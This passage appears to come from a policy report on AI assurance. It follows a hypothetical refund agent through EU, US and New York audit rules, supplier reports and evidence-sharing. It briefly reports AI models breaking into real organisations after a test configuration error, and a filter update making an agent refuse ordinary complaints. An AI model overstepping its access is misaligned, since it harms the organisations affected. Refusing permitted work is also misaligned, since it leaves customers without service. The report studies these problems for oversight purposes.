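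Six experts, interviewed separately, mostly thought the method was sound. Three wanted changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as a separate role for integrators. The refund agent would need that role. One of the three also could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assessment. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, and PwC, which sells AI assurance, provided part of the funding.

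The trials also collected no information on outcomes, such as the models' recorded performance. They give some evidence that the interviews find problems in how organisations work, but hardly any about the half of the method that concerns outcomes.

### Does good process lead to safe behaviour?

Management-system certificates, SOC 2 reports and the accord's audits are more useful if companies with good procedures tend to produce safer AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues say it is widely accepted that design and governance shape how a system later behaves. But they do not claim to have shown that the link is causal, and they say that doing so would take long studies in several fields.

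There is better evidence that bad process can cause harm. The Claude models' break-ins at real organisations, for example, followed a configuration error that a routine check before each test might have caught.

Following a training procedure correctly doesn't guarantee a safe model. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning, some runs produced much less safe models than others. An auditor who checked only whether the engineers had followed the procedure would have passed every run. A more useful audit would also check whether they tested each new model and whether a bad result stopped its release, because those steps could catch the less safe models.

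Comparing companies with and without certificates would not show whether certification reduces failures. Suppose 10 of 100 certified companies had a serious AI failure in a year, against 20 of 100 others. Certification might have halved the failures, or rich, careful companies might be more likely both to buy certificates and to build reliable systems. A fairer test would take companies that all want a certificate, choose at random which of them get help obtaining one first, and compare their systems a year later. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a similar comparison over time between teams that use their method and teams that keep to their existing practices.

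Their separate grades for process and outcomes could also help researchers see, after several hundred assessments, whether systems with good process grades usually get good outcome grades too. However, an assessor impressed by a company's paperwork might be generous with both. When the software firm shows the retailer a certificate, the retailer can try a simpler check by asking for the last test result that made the firm delay or change a release. If the firm's procedures affect how the agent behaves, someone there should be able to name one.

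## Who does the law make responsible for which assessment?

Companies can refuse an assessment under the White House accord and the voluntary standards. A law can require one, but lawmakers then have to choose which company does the work, and they sometimes choose one that can't do it. The European Union has given duties to every company in the chain. American measures on outside audits mostly concern the largest developers, while a New York City law makes employers responsible for audits of hiring tools they usually bought from another company.

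None of these laws requires much of the companies behind the refund agent. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for AI systems to those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. An agent that handles complaints about coats is not high-risk, so the software firm mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

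A second hypothetical product illustrates the law better. The software firm uses the same rented model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and the retailer uses that tool to hire shop staff.

### How the EU divides the duties

The AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) matches these terms to the companies in the chain. The AI company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the hiring tool, and the retailer is the deployer.

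| Role | Name in the Act | What it must assess | Who does the checking | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Provider of the model | Document how it trained and tested the model | The developer | August 2025 |
| Developer of one of the most powerful models | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model under attack, and assess and reduce large-scale risks | The developer | August 2025 |
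| Integrator of a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy and robustness | Usually the integrator; an outside body for some biometric systems and regulated products | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Deployer | Monitor the system in use; some must also assess its effects on people's rights | The deployer | As for the integrator |

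Article 53 requires the developer to document its training and testing, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. It sets no minimum score on any test. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

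These duties suit the developer, because nobody else can search the training records or test the company's own computers. But Article 55 lets the developer assess itself. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), following the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. Only official European standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

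The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will judge their evaluations.

### Who assesses a high-risk system?

Before selling its hiring tool, the software firm must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries out this procedure, called conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, the firm does it alone. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documents with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as the documents describe.

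An outside assessor, called a notified body, is involved in only some cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that among the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit and education, only biometric systems can require one. A maker of biometric systems can still do its own assessment if it has fully applied the official standards. For AI inside a product that already has its own safety law, such as a medical device, the manufacturer follows that product's procedure, which may involve a notified body.

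The integrator is a sensible choice for most of this work, since it can run the assembled tool and change it when a test goes badly. But it also wants to sell the tool. An integrator that finds its tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men has to decide, without outside review, whether the difference is large enough to delay the launch.

The firm's limited access to the model is also a weakness, as Punzi and colleagues found for recruitment systems. The amended Article 25 addresses this by requiring the software firm and the AI company to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. How much the requirement helps will depend on the contracts, and a small firm that rents a model from a very large company will probably receive the same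 standard terms as every other customer.

Notified bodies are independent, but many know more about lifts or medical devices than about language models. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, a body already approved to assess certain regulated products may also assess the AI in them, provided the authorities have checked its independence and competence. It must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

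### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay was that assessors had almost no standards to assess against. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament reports that the first official standard, which covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026. The remaining standards were still in development. Until they are published, a firm that assesses its own hiring tool must also decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

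A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. That rule makes sense for a machine that leaves the factory finished, but it is harder to apply to the hiring tool, because the AI company may replace the underlying model twice a year. Whether anyone has to assess the tool could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

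### When a company changes role

Under Article 25, another company takes over the integrator's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

The last of these could surprise the retailer. If its manager starts using the refund agent to rank job applicants because it summarises text well, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to carry out the conformity assessment, even though it employs no engineers.

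The 2026 amendments give such a company some help by requiring the original provider to hand over enough documentation for an assessment, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. Many software firms will presumably add this prohibition to their terms. The retailer would then have the full duty to verify the tool but no right to the information it needs for that.

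This duty is less unfair than it looks, because the retailer can avoid it by not using a refund agent to hire people. The rule seems designed to discourage companies from repurposing systems they cannot check, but it can deter only companies that know about it.

### When does changing a model make a company its provider?

A company that modifies a general-purpose model may also take on the developer's duties, but only for the modification. Under an indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company does not know that figure, it uses a third of the computing threshold that defines the relevant class of model.

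The software firm would fall far below this threshold. Suppose the AI company used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the model, so the threshold is 10²⁵. The firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old support chats of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or about 50 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each of the model's parameters, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or about one 330,000th of the threshold.

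Yet Cao and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with only 1,600 harmless examples. The amount of computing is easy to measure and is a fairly good guide to how much ability a company could have added, but a poor guide to how much safety it has removed. Teichmann, writing in June 2026, still described the boundary as a grey area and suggested that regulators might look at how far the model's behaviour had changed. That would be closer to what matters, but the software firm would have to test the model before knowing whether the law required it to.

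If the firm sells a hiring tool, it is still the provider of that system despite the Commission's threshold, and it must assess the whole system, including the fine-tuned model. But if it fine-tunes a model for the refund agent, which is not high-risk, the Act does not clearly require anyone to repeat the developer's safety tests on the changed model.

### What the deployer has to find out

Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also suspend the system and tell the provider if it finds a serious risk.

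These are mostly monitoring duties. The Act doesn't expressly require the retailer to measure whether the hiring tool works on its own applicants, although only the retailer knows whom it hired and how they performed. The University of Michigan only discovered how often Epic's sepsis model failed because researchers tested it on local patients. A hospital could fulfil its basic monitoring duty under the Act without such a study.

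The amendments remove one obstacle to checking a tool for bias. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to do this, and data protection law generally restricts the use of such data. The European Union now lets deployers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under several safeguards. The provision expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

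Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people will oversee the system. A bank can describe most of this better than the AI company could. The retailer is exempt, even though someone it turns down for a job may lose as much as someone refused a loan.

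A newer rule fits each party's duties fairly well to what that party can know. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable result of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so deployers don't have to audit safeguards that they could not have built.

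Supervision is also divided among regulators. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the hiring tool discriminated, a national authority would investigate the software firm and the retailer, and might need the AI Office's help to learn anything about the model.

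### Outside audits in American states

Recent US laws about outside assessment focus on the companies that train the most powerful models.

| Measure | Status | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Frontier developers must get an independent audit every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | State bodies must develop standards for verifiers and register AI auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law, but orders only a study | A state commission must recommend how to license verifiers |
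| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Federal agencies must prepare to test models before release |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Large frontier developers would hire a licensed verifier |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law | Employers must have a bias audit of their hiring tools |

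The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the state measures of 2026. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of these measures, and it presents them as a success. Only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. It also requires frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results.

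The Illinois duty falls on the developer, which can fulfil it because it has the records and the staff and can give the auditor access to both. The law helps with the problem that METR faced at Anthropic, where the developer's goodwill determined what outsiders could check. It does less for companies further down the chain. The software firm would learn very little from an audit of catastrophic risk about whether the model favours applicants with English names.

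California and Virginia are working on the supply of auditors, with measures based on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to check developers. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for IVOs. Its companion law, AB 1405, creates a register and prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's commission is to recommend a licensing system, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

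A register of auditors gives a buyer a list of names and perhaps a way to remove the worst ones, but it doesn't establish that a registered auditor can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The state needs standards for that. California passed its rule on who may audit in the same year that it asked working groups to decide what an audit should contain.

### What Congress and the president have proposed

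The most detailed American plan for IVOs is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and again every six months.

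The verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any important limits on what it saw. If new information made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier would have seven days to tell the government. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The IVO would also have a harder job than an auditor under the White House accord, who checks only whether controls work as the company intended. The IVO would have to judge whether the controls are good enough, which under the draft means that they ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons assistance or loss of control.

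Probably no one can verify this yet. METR had unusually good access to evidence about Anthropic's models and still could not confidently rule out misalignment. An IVO would need to rule it out confidently, then weigh the remaining risk against benefits such as faster medical research. The draft would also require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had approved turned out not to be safe enough. This would give verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it may also discourage competent organisations from applying.

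The software firm would learn little from these audits, because the draft exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. It would have to rely on the report the developer publishes on each model, which must include the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of any outside involvement. The draft does not directly cover most deployers, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

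The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, the Illinois audit requirement would probably be among the first overridden. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several and be audited twice as often. But they would not be audited in the months before the federal system was ready, unless Congress planned the transition carefully.

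In July, Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. The bill keeps independent audits and incident reporting, with requirements that vary by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

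Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that President Trump's order on pre-release testing encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier version set the period at 90 days. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. The order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or approval for release.

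Government testers are well placed to check for dangerous cyber abilities, and the order's thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's code. But the order doesn't give them a right to access the model. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the testing, or allow it and release the model despite the result.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 puts the duty on the deployer, and the city has enforced it since July 2023, long enough to produce some evidence. An employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The vendor that built the tool has no duty under this law.

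The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the "impact ratio" for women is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, but may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

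To calculate the ratio, an auditor needs the tool's results and the applicants' sex and ethnicity. The retailer may have asked applicants for their sex and ethnicity, but the results may be on the vendor's servers. If the retailer has hired only 30 people, it will also have too little data to show much. The city therefore lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, provided the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. Vendors can commission such an audit once and give it to all their customers.

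Pooling makes the audit feasible, but the result then describes the whole pool rather than any one employer. If the retailer supplies 1,000 of the 50,000 applicants in the pool, the tool could treat the retailer's female applicants badly with little effect on the published ratio. The retailer would have fulfilled its legal duty without learning whether its own hiring is fair.

Few employers appear to have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

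The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or outweighs everything else in the decision, and the employer decides whether its tool meets that test. An employer that says its recruiters always make their own decisions needs no audit. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has ignored the law, has no such tool, or has concluded that its tool is exempt. They also point out that an employer with a bad audit result might prefer to risk a fine rather than publish it.

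A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Few complaints were to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

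Those numbers could reflect the law's decision to burden a party without the data, but its narrow scope, small fines and weak enforcement could explain them just as well. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 16 people who had experience of the law, including auditors. The auditors said it was very difficult in practice to get data from employers and vendors. A vendor could legally refuse to provide it, and the employer, who could be fined, often had no leverage except to take its business elsewhere.

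The EU tries to avoid this through written agreements that oblige suppliers, who have the information, to support the providers who have the legal duty. These agreements protect the builder of a hiring tool more than the employer that buys it. New York could do something similar by requiring vendors to supply the data for an audit, but it would still have to deal with employers who decide that the law does not apply to them.

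### Regulate upstream or downstream?

There is a wider dispute over whether to make developers or the companies downstream of them responsible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's foundation model. The definition includes building software around the model, so it covers the software firm.

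Developers are attractive to regulate because they are few, rich and technically skilled. But companies downstream can undo their work, and can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that techniques applied after training can improve a model's performance on some tests as much as a fivefold or even twentyfold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A law that required assessment of only the original model would not cover these later changes.

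The developer could take responsibility for later changes too. It could test how its model behaves after typical modifications, leave a safety margin, screen its customers, or forbid risky fine-tuning. Many developers already do some of these things. But a developer with full responsibility might ban useful modifications to protect itself, or read and store far more of its customers' conversations. It also can't foresee every use, and it has almost no control over an open model after release, because anyone can download it.

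Putting the duty on downstream companies would let a regulator act against the firm that made the dangerous change. But there are very many such companies. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Most could not afford the evaluations that a large developer runs, and a firm that can only query a model may be unable to fix a fault it finds. New York's experience suggests that a duty on thousands of companies is also very hard to enforce.

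A third option is to make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and the courts. Courts can address harms that legislators didn't foresee, and they would act only on harms that had actually happened. But the injured person would have to prove which company was careless, and that company holds most of the evidence.

Williams and colleagues would start with guidance for everyone and legal duties for developers, who would have to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would watch for harm from modified models and regulate some downstream companies if necessary. In one version of this plan, the rules would cover a company only if the original model was already regulated, and if the company had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or had other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk. The company would then have to register and show that the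 modified model was still safe enough.

This would spare most small firms and catch someone who deliberately strips out a model's refusals, but it handles accidents poorly. A firm that fine-tunes on harmless support chats may weaken the safeguards without knowing it, and if it never tests the result, it may never have reason to believe anything is wrong. A firm that does run a safety test could therefore acquire a legal duty that its less careful competitor avoids. The developer could reduce the problem by warning customers which kinds of fine-tuning are risky, since such a warning would count as a reason to believe. Regulators could also require every firm that fine-tunes a regulated model to repeat a short set of the developer's refusal tests, which the software firm can do and which would cost far less than a full evaluation.

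## How does evidence pass from one party to the next?

A developer's warning about risky fine-tuning helps only if it reaches the software firm and the firm can tell whether it applies. The same is true of test results, audit reports and news of failures. Accountants and car engineers already have ways to rely on another company's assurance without repeating all the work, and both write down the conditions under which it holds.

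### Reports that leave out a supplier

A software company that gets a SOC 2 report usually depends on suppliers, such as the cloud company that runs its servers. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the supplier's controls, and the opinion covers both companies. Under the carve-out method, the accountant leaves the supplier's controls out of the examination. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the software company must then describe what the supplier does and which kinds of control it expects the supplier to have. The company under examination chooses the method, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

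With either method, the company must also list the controls its customers must operate themselves, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* points out. For example, the software firm's report might assume that the retailer closes the accounts of employees who leave. If the retailer forgets, a former employee could approve refunds even though the accountant's opinion is still correct.

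METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers one of METR's own software platforms. The auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, provided that METR's supplier had "applied the complementary controls" that METR's design assumed. Anyone who wants to rely on that conclusion therefore also needs some evidence about the supplier.

Deloitte (2025) lists questions that a customer should ask about such a report. They include whether the dates leave a gap, whether the accountant found exceptions, whether the customer has put in place the controls required of it, and whether it needs separate reports on the suppliers. For the refund agent, the question about suppliers may matter most. The AI company could easily be the supplier that the accountant left out, and the retailer would then have a favourable report that covered the agent but not the model.

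### Parts for a car that does not exist yet

Makers of chips and car software often develop a part before they know which cars it will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how a carmaker can use one.

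The supplier assumes what a car will require of the part, then develops and tests the part against those requirements. It lists them in a safety manual, along with "assumptions of use", the conditions the buyer has to meet. The buyer must check that the assumed requirements match those of its own car and that the assumptions of use hold there. If not, it has to add protection or find another part. The chip maker Microchip gives its customers the same duty in its document *Abbreviations and Definitions*. The buyer also remains responsible for whether the part is safe in combination with the rest of the car's software.

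ZVEI illustrates safety analysis with software that locks the steering column of a parked car. The software must never lock it while the car is moving, so it relies on a speed reading from another of the car's computers. Its programmers can make it reject a reading that was corrupted on the way, but they can't ensure that the other computer measures the speed correctly, so they have to pass that requirement on to whoever designs the whole system.

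The supplier can also hand over its tests. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes a set of tests that checks whether the part behaves the same after installation as it did during development. The AI company could likewise give the software firm its refusal tests as well as the scores, so that the firm could run the tests on the finished agent and see whether the scores still applied.

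The comparison with cars is weaker for functions the buyer does not need. ISO 26262 allows a part to include such functions if the buyer can ensure that they stay switched off. The refund agent needs very few of its model's abilities, and the others include writing phishing emails. The software firm can instruct the model not to write them and can filter its replies, but it cannot reliably turn the ability off.

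### A chain of claims for the refund agent

A carve-out report and a safety manual both contain claims that, if certain conditions hold, the part does what its maker promises. Engineers call such a claim an assume-guarantee contract. The next company can use that guarantee as one of its own assumptions.

An integrator can use such claims without vouching for its supplier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case for RobotCorp, a company whose coding agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures the agent as configured by RobotCorp, and lists the agent as supplied by Google among the things the case relies on but does not assure.

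For the refund agent, each company could make one claim. Suppose the AI company calls its model version 4.1, and the software firm uses it without fine-tuning. The figures are invented.

| Company | Claim | Conditions | Evidence it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | When the text contains the correct refund, version 4.1 requests a different amount in at most 0.5% of cases | Nobody has fine-tuned the model; the text is in English; the integrator has described the payment function in the recommended format | The results of 600 tests without an error, the tests themselves, and a list of known weaknesses |
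| Software firm | Release 12 of the agent pays the wrong amount in at most 1% of ordinary complaints about clothes | The model is version 4.1; the order record and returns policy are correct | The results of 300 test conversations without an error, how the firm chose them, and the exact model, instructions and tools |
| Retailer | At most 2% of ordinary complaints about clothes end with the wrong refund | The software firm's claim holds; the order record or policy is wrong in at most 1% of cases | A monthly comparison of payments with orders, and a check of a sample of order records |

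The retailer might give its evidence to an insurer, and should also send it back to the software firm.

The retailer gets its 2% by adding two limits. The agent works from a wrong record or policy in at most 1% of cases, and it makes a mistake of its own in at most 1% of the others. Adding these limits doesn't require the errors to be independent, unlike multiplying the error rates of a model and a filter. But the sum may overstate the actual error rate, and it grows with each further source of error.

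Doubt also builds up along a chain of claims. If the retailer is 95% confident in each of three conditions, the probability that all three hold could be as low as 85%. In a long chain, an assessor could approve every claim and still have good reason to distrust the last one, because it depends on all the others.

The software firm uses the AI company's 0.5% to choose a model and to decide where to look for problems. It calculates its own figure from its tests of the finished agent, not from the 0.5%. But it depends on the AI company to tell it whether "version 4.1" is still the same network as last month, because it can't easily test that itself.

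*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on agents that make binding commitments, raises two further questions about any assumption: who takes responsibility for it, and what happens if it fails. The paper also distinguishes what a system's records show from what happened. The records may show a payment within budget even though the service charged extra fees. The agent's log may also show a $90 refund that never reached the customer because the card had expired. The retailer's monthly comparison should therefore use its payment provider's records.

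### When the model changes

Suppose the AI company replaces version 4.1 with version 4.2. The software firm has also claimed that its payment code never refunds more in total than the customer paid for the order, and this claim does not depend on the model.

| Claim | After the change | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's claim about requested amounts | Still true of version 4.1, but no evidence about version 4.2 | The AI company tests version 4.2 |
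| Software firm's claim about wrong payments | Lapses, because a condition has failed | The firm repeats its tests on the finished agent |
| Retailer's claim about wrong refunds | Lapses, because it depends on the firm's claim | The retailer waits for the new result, then checks payments more often for a few weeks |
| Software firm's claim about total refunds | Still holds | Nobody |

The retailer doesn't have to recheck its order records, because the new model has not changed them. If the software firm saved time by running only 60 of its 300 tests, and version 4.2 passed them all, its error rate could still be as high as about 5%, so the firm could no longer claim 1%.

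Other changes affect fewer companies. If the software firm rewrites the agent's instructions, it has to retest the agent, but the AI company doesn't have to do anything. If the retailer starts selling furniture, the software firm's claim still holds for clothes, but somebody has to test the agent on complaints about broken tables.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a main advantage of explicit contracts between components is that a company replacing a foundation model should only have to redo the claims that the change affects, not the whole certification. For the refund agent, this saves a modest amount of work, because most of what the retailer cares about depends on the model.

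### Updates that nobody announces

The software firm can retest only if it knows something has changed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that companies frequently update large commercial models and often replace earlier versions without notice. The product behind a model's name may also include filters and other components. If the developer made a filter stricter, the agent might start refusing complaints about knives or kitchen scissors, even though the version number stayed the same.

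A contract can help by giving the software firm a fixed version, a warning before any change, and access to the old version while it tests the new one. A small firm may not get such terms, but it can run the same 100 test conversations every night. If an update raises the failure rate from almost nothing to 3%, the chance that at least one test will fail on the first night is about 95%. If the rate rises to only 0.5%, the chance is about 39%. Repeating the same conversations the next night adds less than trying new ones.

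*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also describes a way to prove that a product hasn't changed since it was audited. The developer loads the model and its filters into secure hardware, which issues a certificate for exactly what the auditor tested. Each later reply comes with its own certificate, which won't match the original if the developer has changed the model or filters. The software firm would then know about every change, but not whether it mattered. In 2024 the method was too slow and expensive for more than a few critical systems, and developers might change their products more often than auditors could test them.

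### What developers pass down now

Developers give customers most of their information in a few kinds of document. A model card summarises a model's purpose and how the developer made and tested it. A system card usually adds a longer account of safety results and describes the safeguards. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation to companies that build on those models.

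These documents can include outside evidence, though the developer chooses it. In a submission on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* page, OpenAI says it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards where possible and relevant. It gives the example of the card for its model o1, which included tests by Apollo and METR.

The software firm needs to know the test conditions as much as the results. If a card gives a refusal rate of 98% but omits the instructions, settings and filters that produced it, the firm can't tell whether that rate will hold in its own product. A carmaker has the same problem when a supplier's safety manual omits the assumptions of use.

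Developers publish less information than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering a particular piece of information, such as where the training data came from. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

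Some of the fall may come from stricter scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the indicators and required more useful information for several of them. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

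Several of the gaps affect integrators directly. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so customers could not tell how much a high score reflected memorization. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and components.

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses were much more open than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. The software firm may also get information under a confidentiality agreement that the index doesn't count. A high score shows that a company publishes a lot, but not that its model is safe. The index dates from December 2025, before the European Commission could fine developers for poor documentation, so newer models may come with better documentation.

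### What should pass back up

The AI company also needs to hear from retailers about faults. Suppose the retailer finds that the agent paid a customer twice. The retailer tells the software firm, which discovers that the model requested the payment twice and tells the AI company. A useful report would give the version of each component, what the agent did and should have done, and how many conversations the retailer searched to find the fault.

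Rare faults are much easier to recognise when many retailers send their reports to one place. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a retailer with 50,000 conversations a year will see it about once every two years and probably treat it as a one-off. If the software firm has 200 such customers, it could receive 100 reports a year.

It receives them only if the shops notice the fault and know where to report it. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which draws on a 2024 workshop with GitHub, the non-profit Partnership on AI recommends that model developers, hosting services and application developers all have secure channels for incident reports. It also suggests they contribute anonymised data to shared collections such as the AI Incident Database.

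Logs contain failures that nobody noticed, as well as the ordinary conversations needed to calculate a failure rate, but they are much harder to share. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* says that sharing them may expose sensitive personal information and reveal how a company uses the model in its product. It also says it is unclear how a developer and the company that builds on its model should divide the duty to provide access. In 2024, the paper reported no known case of a model provider making such logs widely available, even in a form that protected privacy.

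Both conflicts arise with the refund agent. Its logs contain customers' names and addresses, and the instructions the software firm spent months writing. The AI company might sell a customer-service agent of its own, so the firm has good reason not to show it which instructions work.

Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, suggests three ways for researchers to learn how people use chatbots, each with a drawback:

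- Users can donate their own conversations, but the people who do so may be unrepresentative.
- Companies can publish statistics, but they can choose methods and figures that suit them.
- Companies can give researchers access to the logs, or run the researchers' queries for them, but direct access in particular puts privacy at risk.

Nicholas considered only popular consumer chatbots. He left out business-to-business services because of their trade secrets, and the refund agent is one of those harder cases.

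Even full access to the logs might not be enough. Nicholas gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding an unpaid sum. The email could be part of a fraud or a polite reminder to a colleague. If the AI company saw the agent request a $180 refund, it would not know from that request alone that the retailer owed only $90. The company needs both the conversation and the retailer's judgement of what went wrong.

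For many purposes, the companies can avoid sharing conversations. The AI company could write a short program that counts repeated payment requests, and the software firm could run it on its own logs and send back only the totals. To demonstrate a fault, the firm could replace the customer with an invented one and cut its instructions down to a few harmless lines. If the fault then disappears, the firm has to decide how much of the original to show.

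### Models that anyone can download

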